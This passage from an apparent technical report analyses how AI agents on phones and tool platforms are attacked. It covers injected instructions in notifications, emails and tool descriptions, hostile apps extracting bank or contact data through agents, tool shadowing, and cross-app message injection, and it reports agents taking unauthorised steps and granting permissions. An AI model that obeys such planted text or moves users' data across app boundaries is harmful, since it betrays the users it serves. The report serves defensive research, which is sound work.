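A more recent study measured success rates, though on experimental agents instead of Gemini. These agents operate apps through Android's accessibility interface, which gives programs a structured description of the screen. Screen readers for blind users depend on this interface, and many phone agents use it because it takes less computation and is more reliable than interpreting screenshots. The description can include text that never appears on the screen.

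*Not an A11y* (Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues, August 2026) reports 420 trials on physical phones, using two agent frameworks, MobileRun and Mobile-Use, with two open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 35B. Hostile text appeared in nine locations, including notifications, web pages, calendar entries and the notes field of a contact. In almost every case, the text told the agent to leave its task, open the phone's settings and report the build number, a harmless detail that identifies the software version.

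| Framework and model | Agent adopted the injected goal | Agent took at least one unauthorised step | Attack fully succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileRun, Gemma 4 31B | 92.2% | 88.9% | 82.2% |
| Mobile-Use, Gemma 4 31B | 85.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| MobileRun, Qwen3.6 35B | 57.8% | 56.1% | 54.4% |
| Mobile-Use, Qwen3.6 35B | 32.5% | 27.5% | 15.0% |

The comparison between frameworks is slightly unfair to MobileRun. One of the nine attacks altered guidance documents that only MobileRun uses, and it succeeded in all twenty trials. Without that attack, the attack success rates against MobileRun fall to 80% with Gemma and about 49% with Qwen, which still leaves a large gap between the frameworks with Qwen.

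The success rate depended heavily on where the text appeared. In MobileRun, an instruction disguised as an item in a grocery list succeeded in 90% of trials with either model. A message that another app displayed over the screen succeeded in 50% with Gemma and 5% with Qwen. Agents seem to follow hostile text more readily when it is in something the user asked them to read. This is a bad sign for agent APIs, because functions such as email search return that kind of content.

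The software around the model also affects whether an attack succeeds. The grocery-list attack usually worked on Qwen in MobileRun, but it failed in all five trials on Qwen in Mobile-Use, which divides the work among several specialised components. An injected web page still succeeded in four out of five trials on Qwen in Mobile-Use.

Text hidden from the user also worked, succeeding in 95% of MobileRun trials with Gemma and 65% with Qwen. A person watching the screen would have had no warning. Giving the agent a screenshot as well lowered the overall success rate in three of four comparisons and raised it slightly in the other.

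These figures are rough because each attack had only five trials per configuration, and settings pages left open from earlier trials may have made some attacks easier. The models are also much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the results don't show how often Gemini would fail.

### Rates for current models

OpenAI reported on 7 October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of injections placed directly in the conversation and 97.13% of indirect ones, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). The remaining 2.87% of indirect attacks succeeded, compared with 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol in August, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). This looks like a modest improvement if the two tests were comparable.

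An average robustness score can hide a weakness to one type of attack. The security vendor NeuralTrust pointed out that in OpenAI's June results, GPT-5.6 Sol scored a perfect 1.000 for robustness against attacks through connectors but 0.910 against attacks through function calls. Function calls are closer to what an agent API does.

Anthropic's results also vary with the setting. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that all 200 attempts at an attack failed when Claude Opus 4.6 worked in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards.

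Newer Claude models resist injection better on at least one outside test. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on security company Gray Swan's injection benchmark. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on an external benchmark for indirect injection. Fable 5.1, the public version, uses the same model with more safeguards.

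Google's Gemini 4 Carbon may be even harder to attack. In November 2026, *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from another security vendor, PromptArmor, claimed to be the only known test in which any attack on the model had succeeded.

Models have probably become much more resistant overall. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* cites an early benchmark of 1,054 cases in which attacks succeeded against a GPT-4 agent about a quarter of the time. But researchers used different attacks and definitions of success, so the drop from 25% to 3% is only a rough measure of progress.

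Some of the improvement may also be specific to familiar attacks. OpenAI built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and used its injections to train GPT-5.6, which OpenAI says became "highly resistant to GPT‑Red's attacks". The company's August results include a failure rate of about 0.05% on direct attacks, which GPT-Red also generated. These results are good evidence that the training worked against GPT-Red, but weaker evidence that it works against attackers who use other methods.

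### Why a low rate may not be enough

If each hostile item succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* items succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 1% success rate and 200 items, this is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. At GPT-6 Sol's reported rate, an attacker would need only 24 items for an even chance of at least one success.

The calculation assumes that all 200 items are hostile, that the agent reads every one, and that each has the same chance of succeeding, independently of the others. Two hundred ordinary emails would carry far less risk. A successful injection also does little harm if the agent can't call a dangerous function.

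Real attempts are not independent, since an agent that has rejected a text will probably reject it again. If they were independent, the 17.8% success rate of a single attempt against Opus 4.6 would rise to about 98% after 20 attempts, but it was only 78.6% after 200. Some of the test scenarios were presumably much harder to attack than others.

An attacker can also improve the text between attempts, so the danger is greater than the formula suggests. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) tested an email assistant that should not have sent any messages. Ordinary test emails got it to send a message 0.67% of the time. A second model then wrote emails for 150 scenarios, with feedback after every failure and up to three series of fifteen attempts for each scenario. The assistant eventually sent a message in 96.7% of the scenarios.

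Persistence explains only part of that increase, because the attacking model's first email already worked in 61.4% of cases. The attacking model could read the assistant's standing instructions, which real attackers may not be able to do. But the best emails also worked unchanged on three other models, in 63.3% to 92.6% of cases. An attacker could therefore practise on one assistant, then send a single email to a victim who uses a different model.

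Attackers may not care which users they reach. If 10,000 people's agents each read one hostile email, and each email has a 1% chance of success, the expected number of victims is 100, even if the attempts are not independent.

### Could a model ever be immune?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that better training may never solve the problem completely. In their example, an email requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The email can be dangerous without containing a hidden command, because the claim of approval may be false. An agent that believes every such claim will pay fraudulent refunds, and it can't solve this by ignoring them all because it would then refuse genuine requests.

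The proof compares a real approval, which the agent should act on, with one that an attacker has invented. The two situations look identical to the agent, so it must act with the same probability, *p*, in both. It carries out the attack with probability *p* and blocks the genuine request with probability 1 − *p*, so reducing one error increases the other by the same amount.

The proof does not establish that an agent will always face two situations that look the same. The agent can tell them apart if it can check the approval in the company's records, verify the sender cryptographically or ask the user. The paper's broader claim, that attackers will always find something the agent can't check, is an informal argument, and the paper says it doesn't make defences futile.

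Their experiments support the more limited point that current defences handle false claims badly. They wrote pairs of emails that differed only in whether one clause claimed the assistant had authority to act. Two of Meta's injection detectors distinguished the versions about as well as chance. The detectors received only the email, not the user's request, so they could not check the claim against what the user had authorised. Any filter that examines content alone has the same limitation.

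Training against injections made one Llama model worse at this task. When the user had asked only for a summary, the ordinary model sent unauthorised replies to about half the emails, and the version trained to resist injections did so for more than 85%. Neither model sent anything in response to 4,300 conventional injections, which suggests that a model can do well against recognisable attacks and still judge authority poorly.

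Anthropic's September results also support this. They include Mythos 5.1's record on the injection benchmark, and they also show that it accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. This second finding is only indirect evidence about injections because it comes from a general audit of the model's behaviour.

Clear limits from the user can greatly reduce unauthorised actions. In another of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests, each email thread combined a task the user had authorised with an outside message the user had not authorised. GPT-5.2 sent the message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

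The argument is therefore most convincing for agents with broad, loosely defined jobs. An agent that handles a company's refunds has to decide which claims to accept. But in the recipe task, updating the shopping list never requires forwarding the user's messages, whatever Lisa writes. A system could block forwarding for the whole task without refusing anything the user wanted, and the block would hold even if the model treated everything in her email as true.

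## How can an app obtain data or permissions it was never granted?

A hostile app can obtain data it was never granted without breaking out of its sandbox if a program with more permissions will fetch the data for it. Ordinary Android apps had this problem long before language models began operating phones.

### Permission re-delegation between ordinary apps

Permission re-delegation occurs when an app with a permission performs the protected action for an app without it. *Permission Re-Delegation* (Felt, Wang and colleagues, 2011) treats this as a special case of Hardy's confused deputy, in which the misused authority is a permission granted by the user.

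In one example, the user has let an app send text messages. That app also has a public function that other apps can call to notify someone. A second app, which has no permission to send texts, calls the function. The first app then sends a request to Android to send the text, and Android allows it because the first app has permission.

Felt and colleagues examined 872 apps: the 16 that came with Android 2.2, 756 popular free apps and 100 popular paid ones. Of these, 320 (37%) held sensitive permissions and had a background component that any other app could contact. These apps were only potentially vulnerable, so the researchers searched the system apps for flaws. They found 15 in five apps and built working attacks. Any app could make Settings switch Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or location tracking on and off, because Settings responded to the same message whether it came from its own buttons or from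 another app.

They did not expect developers to solve the problem, since the app that gets misused suffers no harm itself. Instead they proposed IPC Inspection, a change to the operating system. (IPC, or inter-process communication, is the exchange of messages between apps.) When app *D* receives a message from app *R*, the system cuts *D*'s permissions down to those that both apps hold:

*P*ₙₑw(*D*) = *P*(*D*) ∩ *P*(*R*)

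In the example, the first app can't send texts while it handles the second app's request. The system starts a fresh copy of the app to handle each such request, so the copy the user is working with keeps its full permissions.

The Android prototype of IPC Inspection stopped every attack the researchers had found, but it had two deliberate gaps. A reply does not reduce any app's permissions, because otherwise a powerful app would lose permissions each time it asked a weaker one for information. IPC Inspection also does not stop an app from passing on data it obtained legitimately.

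Re-delegation still happens on Android 17. *A Systematic Study of Security Enforcement at Android Inter-Component Boundaries* (Christan, 2026) describes six screens in Google's and Android's own apps that act for callers without the necessary privilege. Three of them display calendar events, contact cards or photos. Christan looked where flaws seemed likely, so the results don't show how common such flaws are.

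### When the intermediary is an agent

The app that sends texts exposes one function, which its developer can protect by checking who is calling. An intermediary that interprets plain language is harder to protect. *Your Voice Assistant is Mine* (Diao, Liu and colleagues, 2014) showed that an Android app with no permissions could use Google's voice assistant to perform protected actions.

An agent can reach far more apps than that assistant could, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that the authority behind an agent's calls may be spread across several people and programs. A hostile app doesn't have to make any calls itself. It can supply text that leads the agent to make them under the agent's own name, so a check on the caller finds nothing wrong.

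IPC Inspection would miss this, because with an agent API the agent calls the app and the hostile text comes back as a reply. Extending the rule to replies would catch it, but after reading results from a few apps, the agent would hold only the permissions that all of them share, which would probably be too few to finish most tasks.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who learns everyone's salary through an agent with administrator access. Limiting the agent to the employee's own permissions would prevent this. On a personal phone, the same limit would not keep data from an unauthorized app, because the user is allowed to see all of it. The system would have to check whether the app receiving the data is allowed to have it.

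### What the MobiBound study tested

*Who Asked for My Data?* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a test framework called MobiBound to measure how often a hostile app can get protected data through an agent. In the main example, a user asks an agent to check a refund in a shopping app. The app claims it must first verify the refund account, and it withholds the answer until the agent supplies a card number and balance from the user's banking app. The agent opens the banking app, reads the details and types them into the shopping app. The sandbox works correctly throughout, because the shopping app never accesses the banking app's files.

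The attacker in this study is the developer of an app that the user has installed and wants to use. Most of the app can work normally. The developer doesn't control the agent, the banking app or the operating system. The app starts each trial without the data or permission to read it. It can make its demand in visible text, because honest apps ask for verification too.

To decide what to test, Wu and colleagues collected 103 entries from the developer documentation for Android, iOS and HarmonyOS, Huawei's operating system. They reduced these to 11 categories of private data:

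- data stored inside individual apps
- contacts
- calendars
- photos and videos
- audio files
- documents
- location
- health and fitness
- motion and body sensors
- text messages (Android only)
- call logs (Android only)

They then matched each category with its protections. The sandbox protects an app's private data. For other data, the user gives an app permission for a whole category, such as all contacts, or for chosen items, such as one photo. This produced 83 scenarios: 34 on Android, 28 on iOS and 21 on HarmonyOS.

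The researchers ran nine agents on Android, seven of them on iOS and four on HarmonyOS, each with five models and five repetitions, for a total of (34 × 9 + 28 × 7 + 21 × 4) × 5 × 5 = 14,650 trials. Before each trial, they planted data with known values. They counted a trial as a success only if the hostile app received those values or used a permission the agent had given it to read the data itself.

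### What crosses the boundary

In 22 of the scenarios, the agent reads data in one app, keeps it in its context and types it into a hostile app. The hostile app gains no new permission and gets only what the agent could see. In a demonstration with the payment app Alipay, it got the merchant, amount, time and reference number of one transaction.

In another 27, the agent uses a sharing function, such as the system's share menu or copy and paste. The hostile app may then receive more than the agent has read. One note that an agent shared from Google Keep contained travel dates, a home address, and a contact's name and phone number.

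In the remaining 34, the agent opens the permission dialog and accepts on the user's behalf, and the hostile app then reads the data directly. With Google Contacts, this gave the app the names and numbers of multiple contacts. The app can keep reading the data after the task ends, for as long as it has the permission.

Felt and colleagues did not address re-entry or sharing, because in both cases the agent obtained the data legitimately before passing it on. Granting an app a permission goes further than re-delegation, in which the deputy only uses its own authority to perform one action for the app.

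### How often it worked

The hostile app got the data in 13,835 of the 14,650 trials (94.44%). The rate was 94.0% on Android, 94.4% on iOS and 96.0% on HarmonyOS, and the app succeeded at least once in each of the 11 data categories. Even for data inside the sandbox, re-entry succeeded in 93.2% of trials and sharing in 90.0%.

| Model | Agent re-entered data | Agent used a sharing function | Agent granted a permission | Overall |
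|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | 99.4% | 98.3% | 99.1% | 98.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.8% | 99.7% | 97.3% | 98.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.2% | 92.7% | 98.5% | 96.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 98.7% | 94.8% | 96.4% | 96.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 80.4% | 83.6% | 81.3% | 81.8% |

The choice of agent mattered much less than the choice of model. Every combination of agent and platform had a success rate between 92% and 97%. But in Deivasigamani and colleagues' tests of injected text, one framework was far more vulnerable than the other with the same model. A likely explanation is that their hostile text was usually meant to draw the agent away from its task, while MobiBound's demand appeared on the page where the agent had to finish the task.

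Agents refused in only 2.4% of all trials. They declined the request in 274 trials and cancelled or denied an operation, nearly always a permission request, in another 83. The other 458 of the 815 failures happened because the agent ran out of steps or got stuck repeating itself.

Wu and colleagues also tested which features of the hostile app made it effective, starting from 391 cases that had succeeded with one agent, Open-AutoGLM. When the app still asked for the data but no longer held back the result, 52% succeeded, even though the agent could have finished the task without fetching the data. When the app held back the result without explaining what it wanted, only 1.8% succeeded, because the agent didn't know what to fetch. Putting the demand in an image instead of text made little difference, with 94% succeeding.

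The study is strong evidence that sandboxes and permissions don't stop this kind of transfer. It is weak evidence of how often Gemini or Siri would comply, because it tested neither assistant and none of its five models is among the strongest of late 2026.

### Eight added defences

Five of the defences were designed to improve the agent's decisions, and three were designed to hide data from it. The researchers tested the first group on Open-AutoGLM with all five models, in 415 trials per defence. They tested the second group on GPT-5.6 Luna with all nine agents, in 200 trials per defence. Those trials covered only data inside apps, not permission requests.

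| Added defence | Success rate without it | Success rate with it |
|---|---|---|
| User forbids new permissions and taking personal data from other apps | 94.2% | 50.1% |
| Security principles in the agent's standing instructions | 94.2% | 93.5% |
| Both of these instructions | 94.2% | 49.4% |
| Check that each action fits the user's task | 94.2% | 73.5% |
| Check that permissions and data transfers stay within the task | 94.2% | 65.8% |
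| Source app blocks screen capture | 98.5% | 54.0% |
| Source app hides its content from the accessibility interface | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Both ways of hiding content | 98.5% | 54.0% |

The user's explicit ban worked well against permission requests, cutting their success rate from 95% to 15%. It did much less against the other two patterns. Agents told not to take personal data from other apps still re-entered it in 76% of trials and shared it in 73%. The check on whether actions fitted the task had no effect on either pattern. Filling in a form looks like part of the job and is harder to recognise as a security decision than accepting a permission.

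Models also differed in how well they obeyed the ban. With it, the success rate fell from 77% to 18% for Gemini 3.7 Flash but was still 67% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that a stated limit reduced unauthorised emails to 12% or less. Their assistant could finish the authorised task without sending the extra email, while MobiBound's agents had to disobey either the app or the user's original request for a result.

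Blocking screen capture stopped every attack on HarmonyOS, more than half of those on Android, and none on iOS. The iOS feature mainly responds to recording and mirroring, so it generally doesn't prevent single screenshots. On Android, some agents could read the same content through another channel. A banking app that blocked every channel would be safe from this attack, but its users could no longer ask an agent to check their balance.

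### Why scanners found nothing

Wu and colleagues submitted all 83 hostile apps to VirusTotal, VirSCAN and Hybrid Analysis, and also submitted the Android and iOS apps to MobSF. None of the scanners flagged any of the apps.

The apps contain forms, permission requests and sharing features, as many legitimate apps do. The agent performs the suspicious actions in other apps, so a scanner that examines only the package has little to detect. The apps had also never circulated, so services that recognise known malware had no sample to match. The researchers did not submit them to any app store, so the result does not show whether a human reviewer who tried the refund page would have noticed the strange request.

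### What would typed functions change?

MobiBound's agents operated screens. With an agent API, the agent instead calls functions with typed arguments, each of which has a name and a fixed kind of value, such as a date or text. This should remove one of the three patterns and weaken another.

An agent that can only call functions can't accept a permission dialog, so a hostile app could not gain a lasting permission by getting the agent to accept one. An app could still offer a function that changes permissions, but a platform could forbid this. The protection is weaker on a phone where the agent can also operate screens, as Gemini can, because it then depends on whether the platform blocks the agent from operating permission dialogs. Wu and colleagues recommend a confirmation that the agent can't give on the user's behalf.

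Apps could still share content directly only where an app offers a function that sends it to another app. Otherwise, a note from Google Keep would be returned to the agent, which would have to pass it on in a second call. The system could then inspect the text before it reached the other app.

Re-entry would still be possible. The agent would receive the bank balance from one function and pass it as an argument to the shopping app's function. The hostile developer writes that function, so they decide which arguments it requires and what it returns when one is missing. On Android, both calls would pass the checks that utzcoz lists, as the calls in the recipe example do. Apple's standard schemas should make it harder to add an argument for a bank balance, although a general text field could still hold the balance.

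Loosely defined text fields, such as "notes" or "context", are common. *ArguShield* (Fu and Fu, 2026) cites a survey of 2,344 specifications for tools that connect to OpenAI's custom GPTs, in which 36.9% had at least one such field.

Agents put more private data in the fields of a tool call than the task needs, even when nobody is attacking them. Fu and Fu gave four models 120 invented tasks in travel, shopping and healthcare, and compared the values in each call with those the task justified. Unauthorised release averaged 81% on ordinary tasks and 77% on high-risk ones, while the agents completed 96% of tasks. *ToolMinimize* (2026) reports a similar problem, with an average of about 3.7 unnecessary private items per call. Both results come from test tasks, not an operating system, but they suggest that a hostile app might sometimes get private data just by offering a suitable text field.

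Typed calls make a check easier to build because each value has a label and a known recipient. Fu and Fu's checker sits between the agent and the tool, and handles each value separately by sending it, withholding it or asking the user. In their main comparison, it reduced unauthorised release from 84% to 9% on ordinary tasks. Task completion stayed at about 97%, though this figure relies on a simulated user who approved every request the task needed.

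A tool can also collect what other tools have produced. In *Les Dissonances*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2025) built hostile tools that posed as useful companions to 66 real tools for LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular toolkits for building agents. The agent could be led to use the hostile companion for at least 75% of the real tools, and in 72% of those cases the companion collected data connected with the real tool. The models are now old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest, but the attacks worked even though all of these tools already had typed arguments.

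An operating system can't simply forbid agents to move data between apps, because some ordinary tasks require it. *From Observations to Authorized Actions* (Ahn and Lee, 2026) examined 81 sensitive values, such as recipients and amounts, in the correct solutions to a set of ordinary agent tasks. Of these values, 44 appeared in the agent's environment but not in the user's request. For example, one user wanted to invite the same people who had been invited to an earlier meeting, and only the calendar listed them.

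Ahn and Lee also come closest to measuring an attack on Android's typed calls. Their agent ran on a modified version of Android. It read other apps through the accessibility interface but acted by calling AppFunctions in an experimental chat app. The attacker used hostile text to try to redirect a message to a target the attacker chose. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and no check on where the content came from, the chat app accepted the attacker's message in all ten trials, even though Android correctly identified the agent each time.

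Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and two Gemini models never chose the attacker's target in 49 to 59 trials each. These models clearly did better than the small one, although zero successes in 49 trials is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 6%. The attack was also simpler than MobiBound's, in which the app made meeting its demand a condition of completing the user's task.

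None of these studies tested MobiBound's scenarios with AppFunctions, App Intents or Windows connectors. The success rate for re-entry might be lower there, because a banking app can choose not to offer its balance as a function. If the app does offer it, the rate might be just as high, because the model would receive the same plausible demand as on a screen. A useful experiment would give the same agent the same tasks through the screen and through these APIs.

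### Holding a tool and being authorised to use it

In the refund example, the agent is allowed to read the bank balance and to send information to the shopping app, but nobody has approved sending the balance to that app. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, distinguishes capability gating, which decides which tools an agent holds, from per-call authorisation, which decides whether the agent may make a particular call, with particular values, in the present circumstances.

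A type check does not establish whether an agent should use a value. If an agent can issue refunds, for example, the toolkit may verify the format of the account number, but an attacker's account number would also pass that check.

Mellafe Zuvic read the public source code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. All three let developers limit which tools an agent has. By default, none of them checks the values in each call against a fixed policy and blocks calls that fail. Developers can add such a check themselves, and Stripe's remote service may have further controls that the public code doesn't show.

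To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, and LangChain ran it. The payment system was a mock-up, and the call was written in advance to stand in for the output of a misled model. A control program called ScopeGate then refused the same call because the account was not on the merchant's approved list.

ScopeGate checks that the policy covers the tool, the values are on approved lists, any payment is below a ceiling, and the call has a key that prevents accidental repetition. It refuses any call that fails one of these checks. The operator sets the rules, and no model may write or change them, because an injection that corrupted the call could then corrupt the rules too.

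In tests, ScopeGate stopped 48 prepared attempts to bypass it and 29 more from a model that learned from each refusal. It allowed all ten legitimate calls in a separate test. An earlier version had let through a payment whose amount was the special value "not a number", because that value never counts as exceeding the limit. The rule was short and fixed but still contained this mistake, which was easy to correct once found.

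The paper also summarises how often 27 models attempted an unauthorised call when hostile text presented it as necessary for the user's task. The average was 60% for 12 cheaper models and 19% for 15 flagship models. In a separate comparison, the same dangerous request was much more effective when the text tied it to the task, with attempts by Mistral Large rising from 3% to 46%. These results fit MobiBound's and suggest that stronger models might have complied less often in its tests. Both sets of figures measure attempts in a sandbox, and the comparison uses one researcher's own test cases.

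Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, reached a similar conclusion about a partly different set of tools. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen had no built-in authorisation by default. MCP's authorisation rules give somewhat more protection because they tie each access token to one server, so another server can't reuse it. But they don't stop a misled agent from making a harmful call to the right server. Dantuluri and Sundi work for a company that sells a product to fill this gap, but they ran the test on LangGraph and inspected the code of the other two toolkits.

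Android's permissions for AppFunctions determine which tools Gemini can use, but the checks that utzcoz describes don't examine the values in a call. Apple goes further by assessing risk before each action, but the type of action and the state of the system may not be enough to tell an order number from a bank balance in the same text field.

ScopeGate suits a merchant whose payouts always go to the same account, but a phone's owner may want to message anyone and has no operator to maintain a list of approved values. For the refund, the right rule would let the shopping app receive the order number and nothing from the bank. Someone or something would have to derive that rule from a one-line request, as task-based permission schemes try to do. If the agent's model derives it after reading the shopping app's page, the hostile developer can influence the rule too.

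## What can a connected app do to the agent itself?

A connected app can influence an agent before the agent calls any of the app's tools, because the agent reads the tool descriptions when deciding what to do. Once the agent calls a tool, the app can also put text in the result. Some platforms let an app send the agent a message or request a response from the agent's model, and some agents accept commands through a network port on the user's machine.

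### Tool descriptions

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) introduced the term "tool poisoning" for hiding instructions in a tool's description. The attack requires the user to connect a hostile MCP server. The model then reads the full description, while the user typically sees only the tool's name or a short summary.

The company demonstrated this on Cursor, a coding agent, with a tool that appeared to add two numbers. When the user asked for a sum, the agent read the user's private keys and a file that can hold passwords for other services, and sent them to the attacker as an extra value in the tool call. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog didn't show the full input, so the user couldn't see the stolen keys.

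A hostile description can also change how an agent uses another server's tool, which Invariant Labs calls shadowing. In a second test, Cursor connected to a trusted server that sent email and a hostile one that supposedly added numbers. The hostile description led the agent to send every email to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient. The agent didn't need to call the hostile tool, so a log that records only which tools ran, as Android's seven-day history roughly does, would show nothing unusual.

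MCP also lets a server change its tool descriptions, so a developer can wait until the user has approved a harmless tool and then make its description hostile. Invariant Labs suggests that the agent store a fingerprint of each description at approval and refuse the tool if the fingerprint changes. That would block a tool whose description changed later, but not one whose description was hostile from the start.

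These were single demonstrations on a 2025 product, with no success rates reported. But a year later, *Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026) confirmed that text in a tool description could still influence GPT-5.5 Thinking. Microsoft reported in June 2026 that attackers had used the technique against a growing range of business agents, though it gave no figures and named no victims.

Microsoft describes an agent that handles invoices and uses an outside server to check bank details. The server's developer changes the tool's description but not its name or the summary users see. When an analyst next asks about a supplier, the agent collects the last thirty unpaid invoices and includes a summary of them in its call to the server. The tool is approved, the analyst has permission to read the invoices, and the server was already on the list of allowed destinations. Microsoft therefore recommends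 that companies review changes to a tool's description as carefully as changes to the agent's standing instructions.

Developers have somewhat less freedom on phones. Android indexes descriptions when the user installs or updates an app, so changing a description would normally require an update. Apple writes the schemas for common actions, which should leave developers less room to hide instructions in them. But an Android agent that searches the index may read descriptions from many developers at once, which shadowing depends on.

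### Tool results

A tool result can contain an injection, as Lisa's email does. Models seem to resist these injections better than hostile tool descriptions, at least in one test. Wang and colleagues put hostile text in the structured data that a tool returned. The text reached GPT-5.5 Thinking, but the model ignored every version they tried. One likely reason is that developers train models to treat results as data, whereas a description is supposed to affect what the model does.

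A result can also exploit a flaw in the runtime, however well the model resists malicious instructions. GitLab's *OpenClaw Vulnerable to Local File Exfiltration* (2026) describes such a flaw in OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's machine. OpenClaw's runtime looked through tool results for references to files it should attach to messages. It didn't check whether a reference came from a trusted source, so a hostile MCP server could name a file on the user's computer and have OpenClaw send it to an outside chat service such as Discord or Slack. The runtime accepted only files in allowed folders, but by default these included the folder for temporary files.

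This was an ordinary programming error, and developers can fix such errors one at a time. A platform that deliberately lets apps write into the agent's context is harder to fix.

### Apps that share one conversation

ChatGPT Apps, which OpenAI launched in October 2025, are third-party programs that run inside a ChatGPT conversation. The catalogue grew from 122 apps in December 2025 to 888 by early May 2026, including 369 added in March. Each app's developer hosts it as an MCP server. Once a user connects an app, ChatGPT's model can call the app's tools in any conversation, even if the user doesn't name the app.

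This is an app platform inside a chat assistant, not an operating system. The design question is the same because in both, one model uses tools from developers who have no reason to trust one another. Android keeps the email app and the shopping-list app in separate sandboxes, but text from both apps enters Gemini's context. The platform's designers have to decide whether text from different apps should share a context, and whether an app may add text to it without being asked.

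In ChatGPT, all the apps in a conversation share one context, which holds the user's messages, the model's answers, and every app's calls and results. This lets a user ask for a flight from one app and then tell ChatGPT to put the departure in another app's calendar. But nothing in the context reliably marks which app wrote what.

ChatGPT also gives every app a way to send the model a message. Developers use it for sensible purposes, such as a recipe app that prompts the model for ingredient substitutions or a language-learning app that prompts it for a practice sentence after a quiz. Wang and colleagues found that 75 of the 888 apps use this interface.

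To test whether one app could interfere with another through this interface, they then wrote a hostile app that found tourist attractions and an honest one that booked hotels.

1. The user asks the attractions app for viewpoints near Tokyo. The app returns a genuine list, and also sends the model a message saying that the user is really going to Osaka.
2. The message stays in the context. Nothing else happens yet.
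3. Later, the user asks for a hotel. The model calls the hotel app's search function with Osaka as the location.
4. The hotel app correctly returns hotels in Osaka, and the user may blame it for the mistake.

Only the model has the authority to call the hotel app, so the attractions app could not have called it directly. The model is the confused deputy, and the hotel app works as intended. In a second version, the message instructed the model to call the hotel app immediately, although the user had not asked for a hotel. An unrequested call is easier to notice, but it could be worse if the function makes a booking or sends a message.

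Both versions of the attack worked on all six models tested: o3, two GPT-5.2 models, GPT-5.3, GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 Thinking. The attack needed different wording on GPT-5.2 Thinking because that model treated the app's message as if the user had written it. An attacker could exploit this by posing as the user and "correcting" the destination.

The study reports whether each attack succeeded against each model, but not how often. The researchers wrote the test apps themselves and never submitted them to OpenAI's store, and all six models tested predate the GPT-6 family. The results are good evidence that the design allows one app to redirect another, but they can't be used to estimate how many users are at risk.

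Wang and colleagues also found that the interface accepted options that OpenAI hadn't documented. One gave an app's message the same priority as the platform's own instructions, and another hid the message from the user. The researchers found no outside app using either option, and the basic attack worked without them.

The paper lists other things a hostile app might do in the same way. It might plant a false preference in ChatGPT's long-term memory, get the model to reveal data that other apps had returned, display a fake login message, or stop the model from calling a competitor's app. The researchers did not test any of these. The memory attack would be the most serious, because the false preference could remain after the conversation ends and even after the user disconnects the app.

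### OpenAI's response and the proposed fix

Wang and colleagues reported the problem to OpenAI on 9 March 2026. OpenAI classified it as out of scope for its bug bounty programme, which at the time treated prompt injection as model behaviour rather than a platform flaw. The interface and its undocumented options were still available to every app in May.

That classification is hard to defend for the undocumented options, because the platform controls a message's priority and whether the user can see it, regardless of what the model does with the message. The classification makes more sense for the basic attack, which depends on the model treating the message as true, although the platform's design still lets one app's text influence calls to another.

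As an interim measure, the researchers propose removing the undocumented options, which outside developers were never promised. They also suggest showing users every message an app sends, labelled with the app's name. ChatGPT could also prompt the user to confirm before the model calls one app just after another has added text.

These measures would make the attack more visible but wouldn't prevent it. The confirmation would also appear during legitimate tasks, such as the recipe example, where the agent reads from the email app and immediately calls the shopping-list app. A hostile message could also avoid triggering the confirmation if the user used a third app before asking for a hotel.

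Removing the messaging interface would break some legitimate apps, and malicious apps could still attack the agent through descriptions and results. Store review would help only a little, because an app can fetch the text of its messages from the developer's server after passing review.

The researchers think the lasting fix is to give each app its own context. The main model would send the hotel app's context only what that app needed, such as the city and dates, and would check what came back before adding it to the conversation. The attractions app's message would stay in that app's own context.

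Separate contexts did not protect Gemini from Nassi and colleagues' invitations, because one agent passed the hostile text back to the coordinating model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their own proposal has this weakness. A model has to read text to check it, and the text may influence the check.

They conclude that no known technique can remove the remaining risk. This is convincing for free text, but an operating system can avoid some of it. If a hotel function may return only names, prices and a city from a fixed list, ordinary code can check most of the answer without a model. A hostile developer would then have to fit an instruction into a hotel's name. Reviews and room descriptions would still be a problem because they are free text, and users generally want to read them.

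### When an app asks the model for a response

MCP also lets a server request text from the agent's model, a feature the standard calls sampling. For example, the developer of a note-taking server could use it to summarise a note without paying for their own model.

The danger depends on what the model's input includes. If the input is only the note, a hostile server gains little except free use of the model. If it includes the whole conversation, the server could request details that other apps had returned. An agent could also add the response to its context, which would give the server another way to influence later calls.

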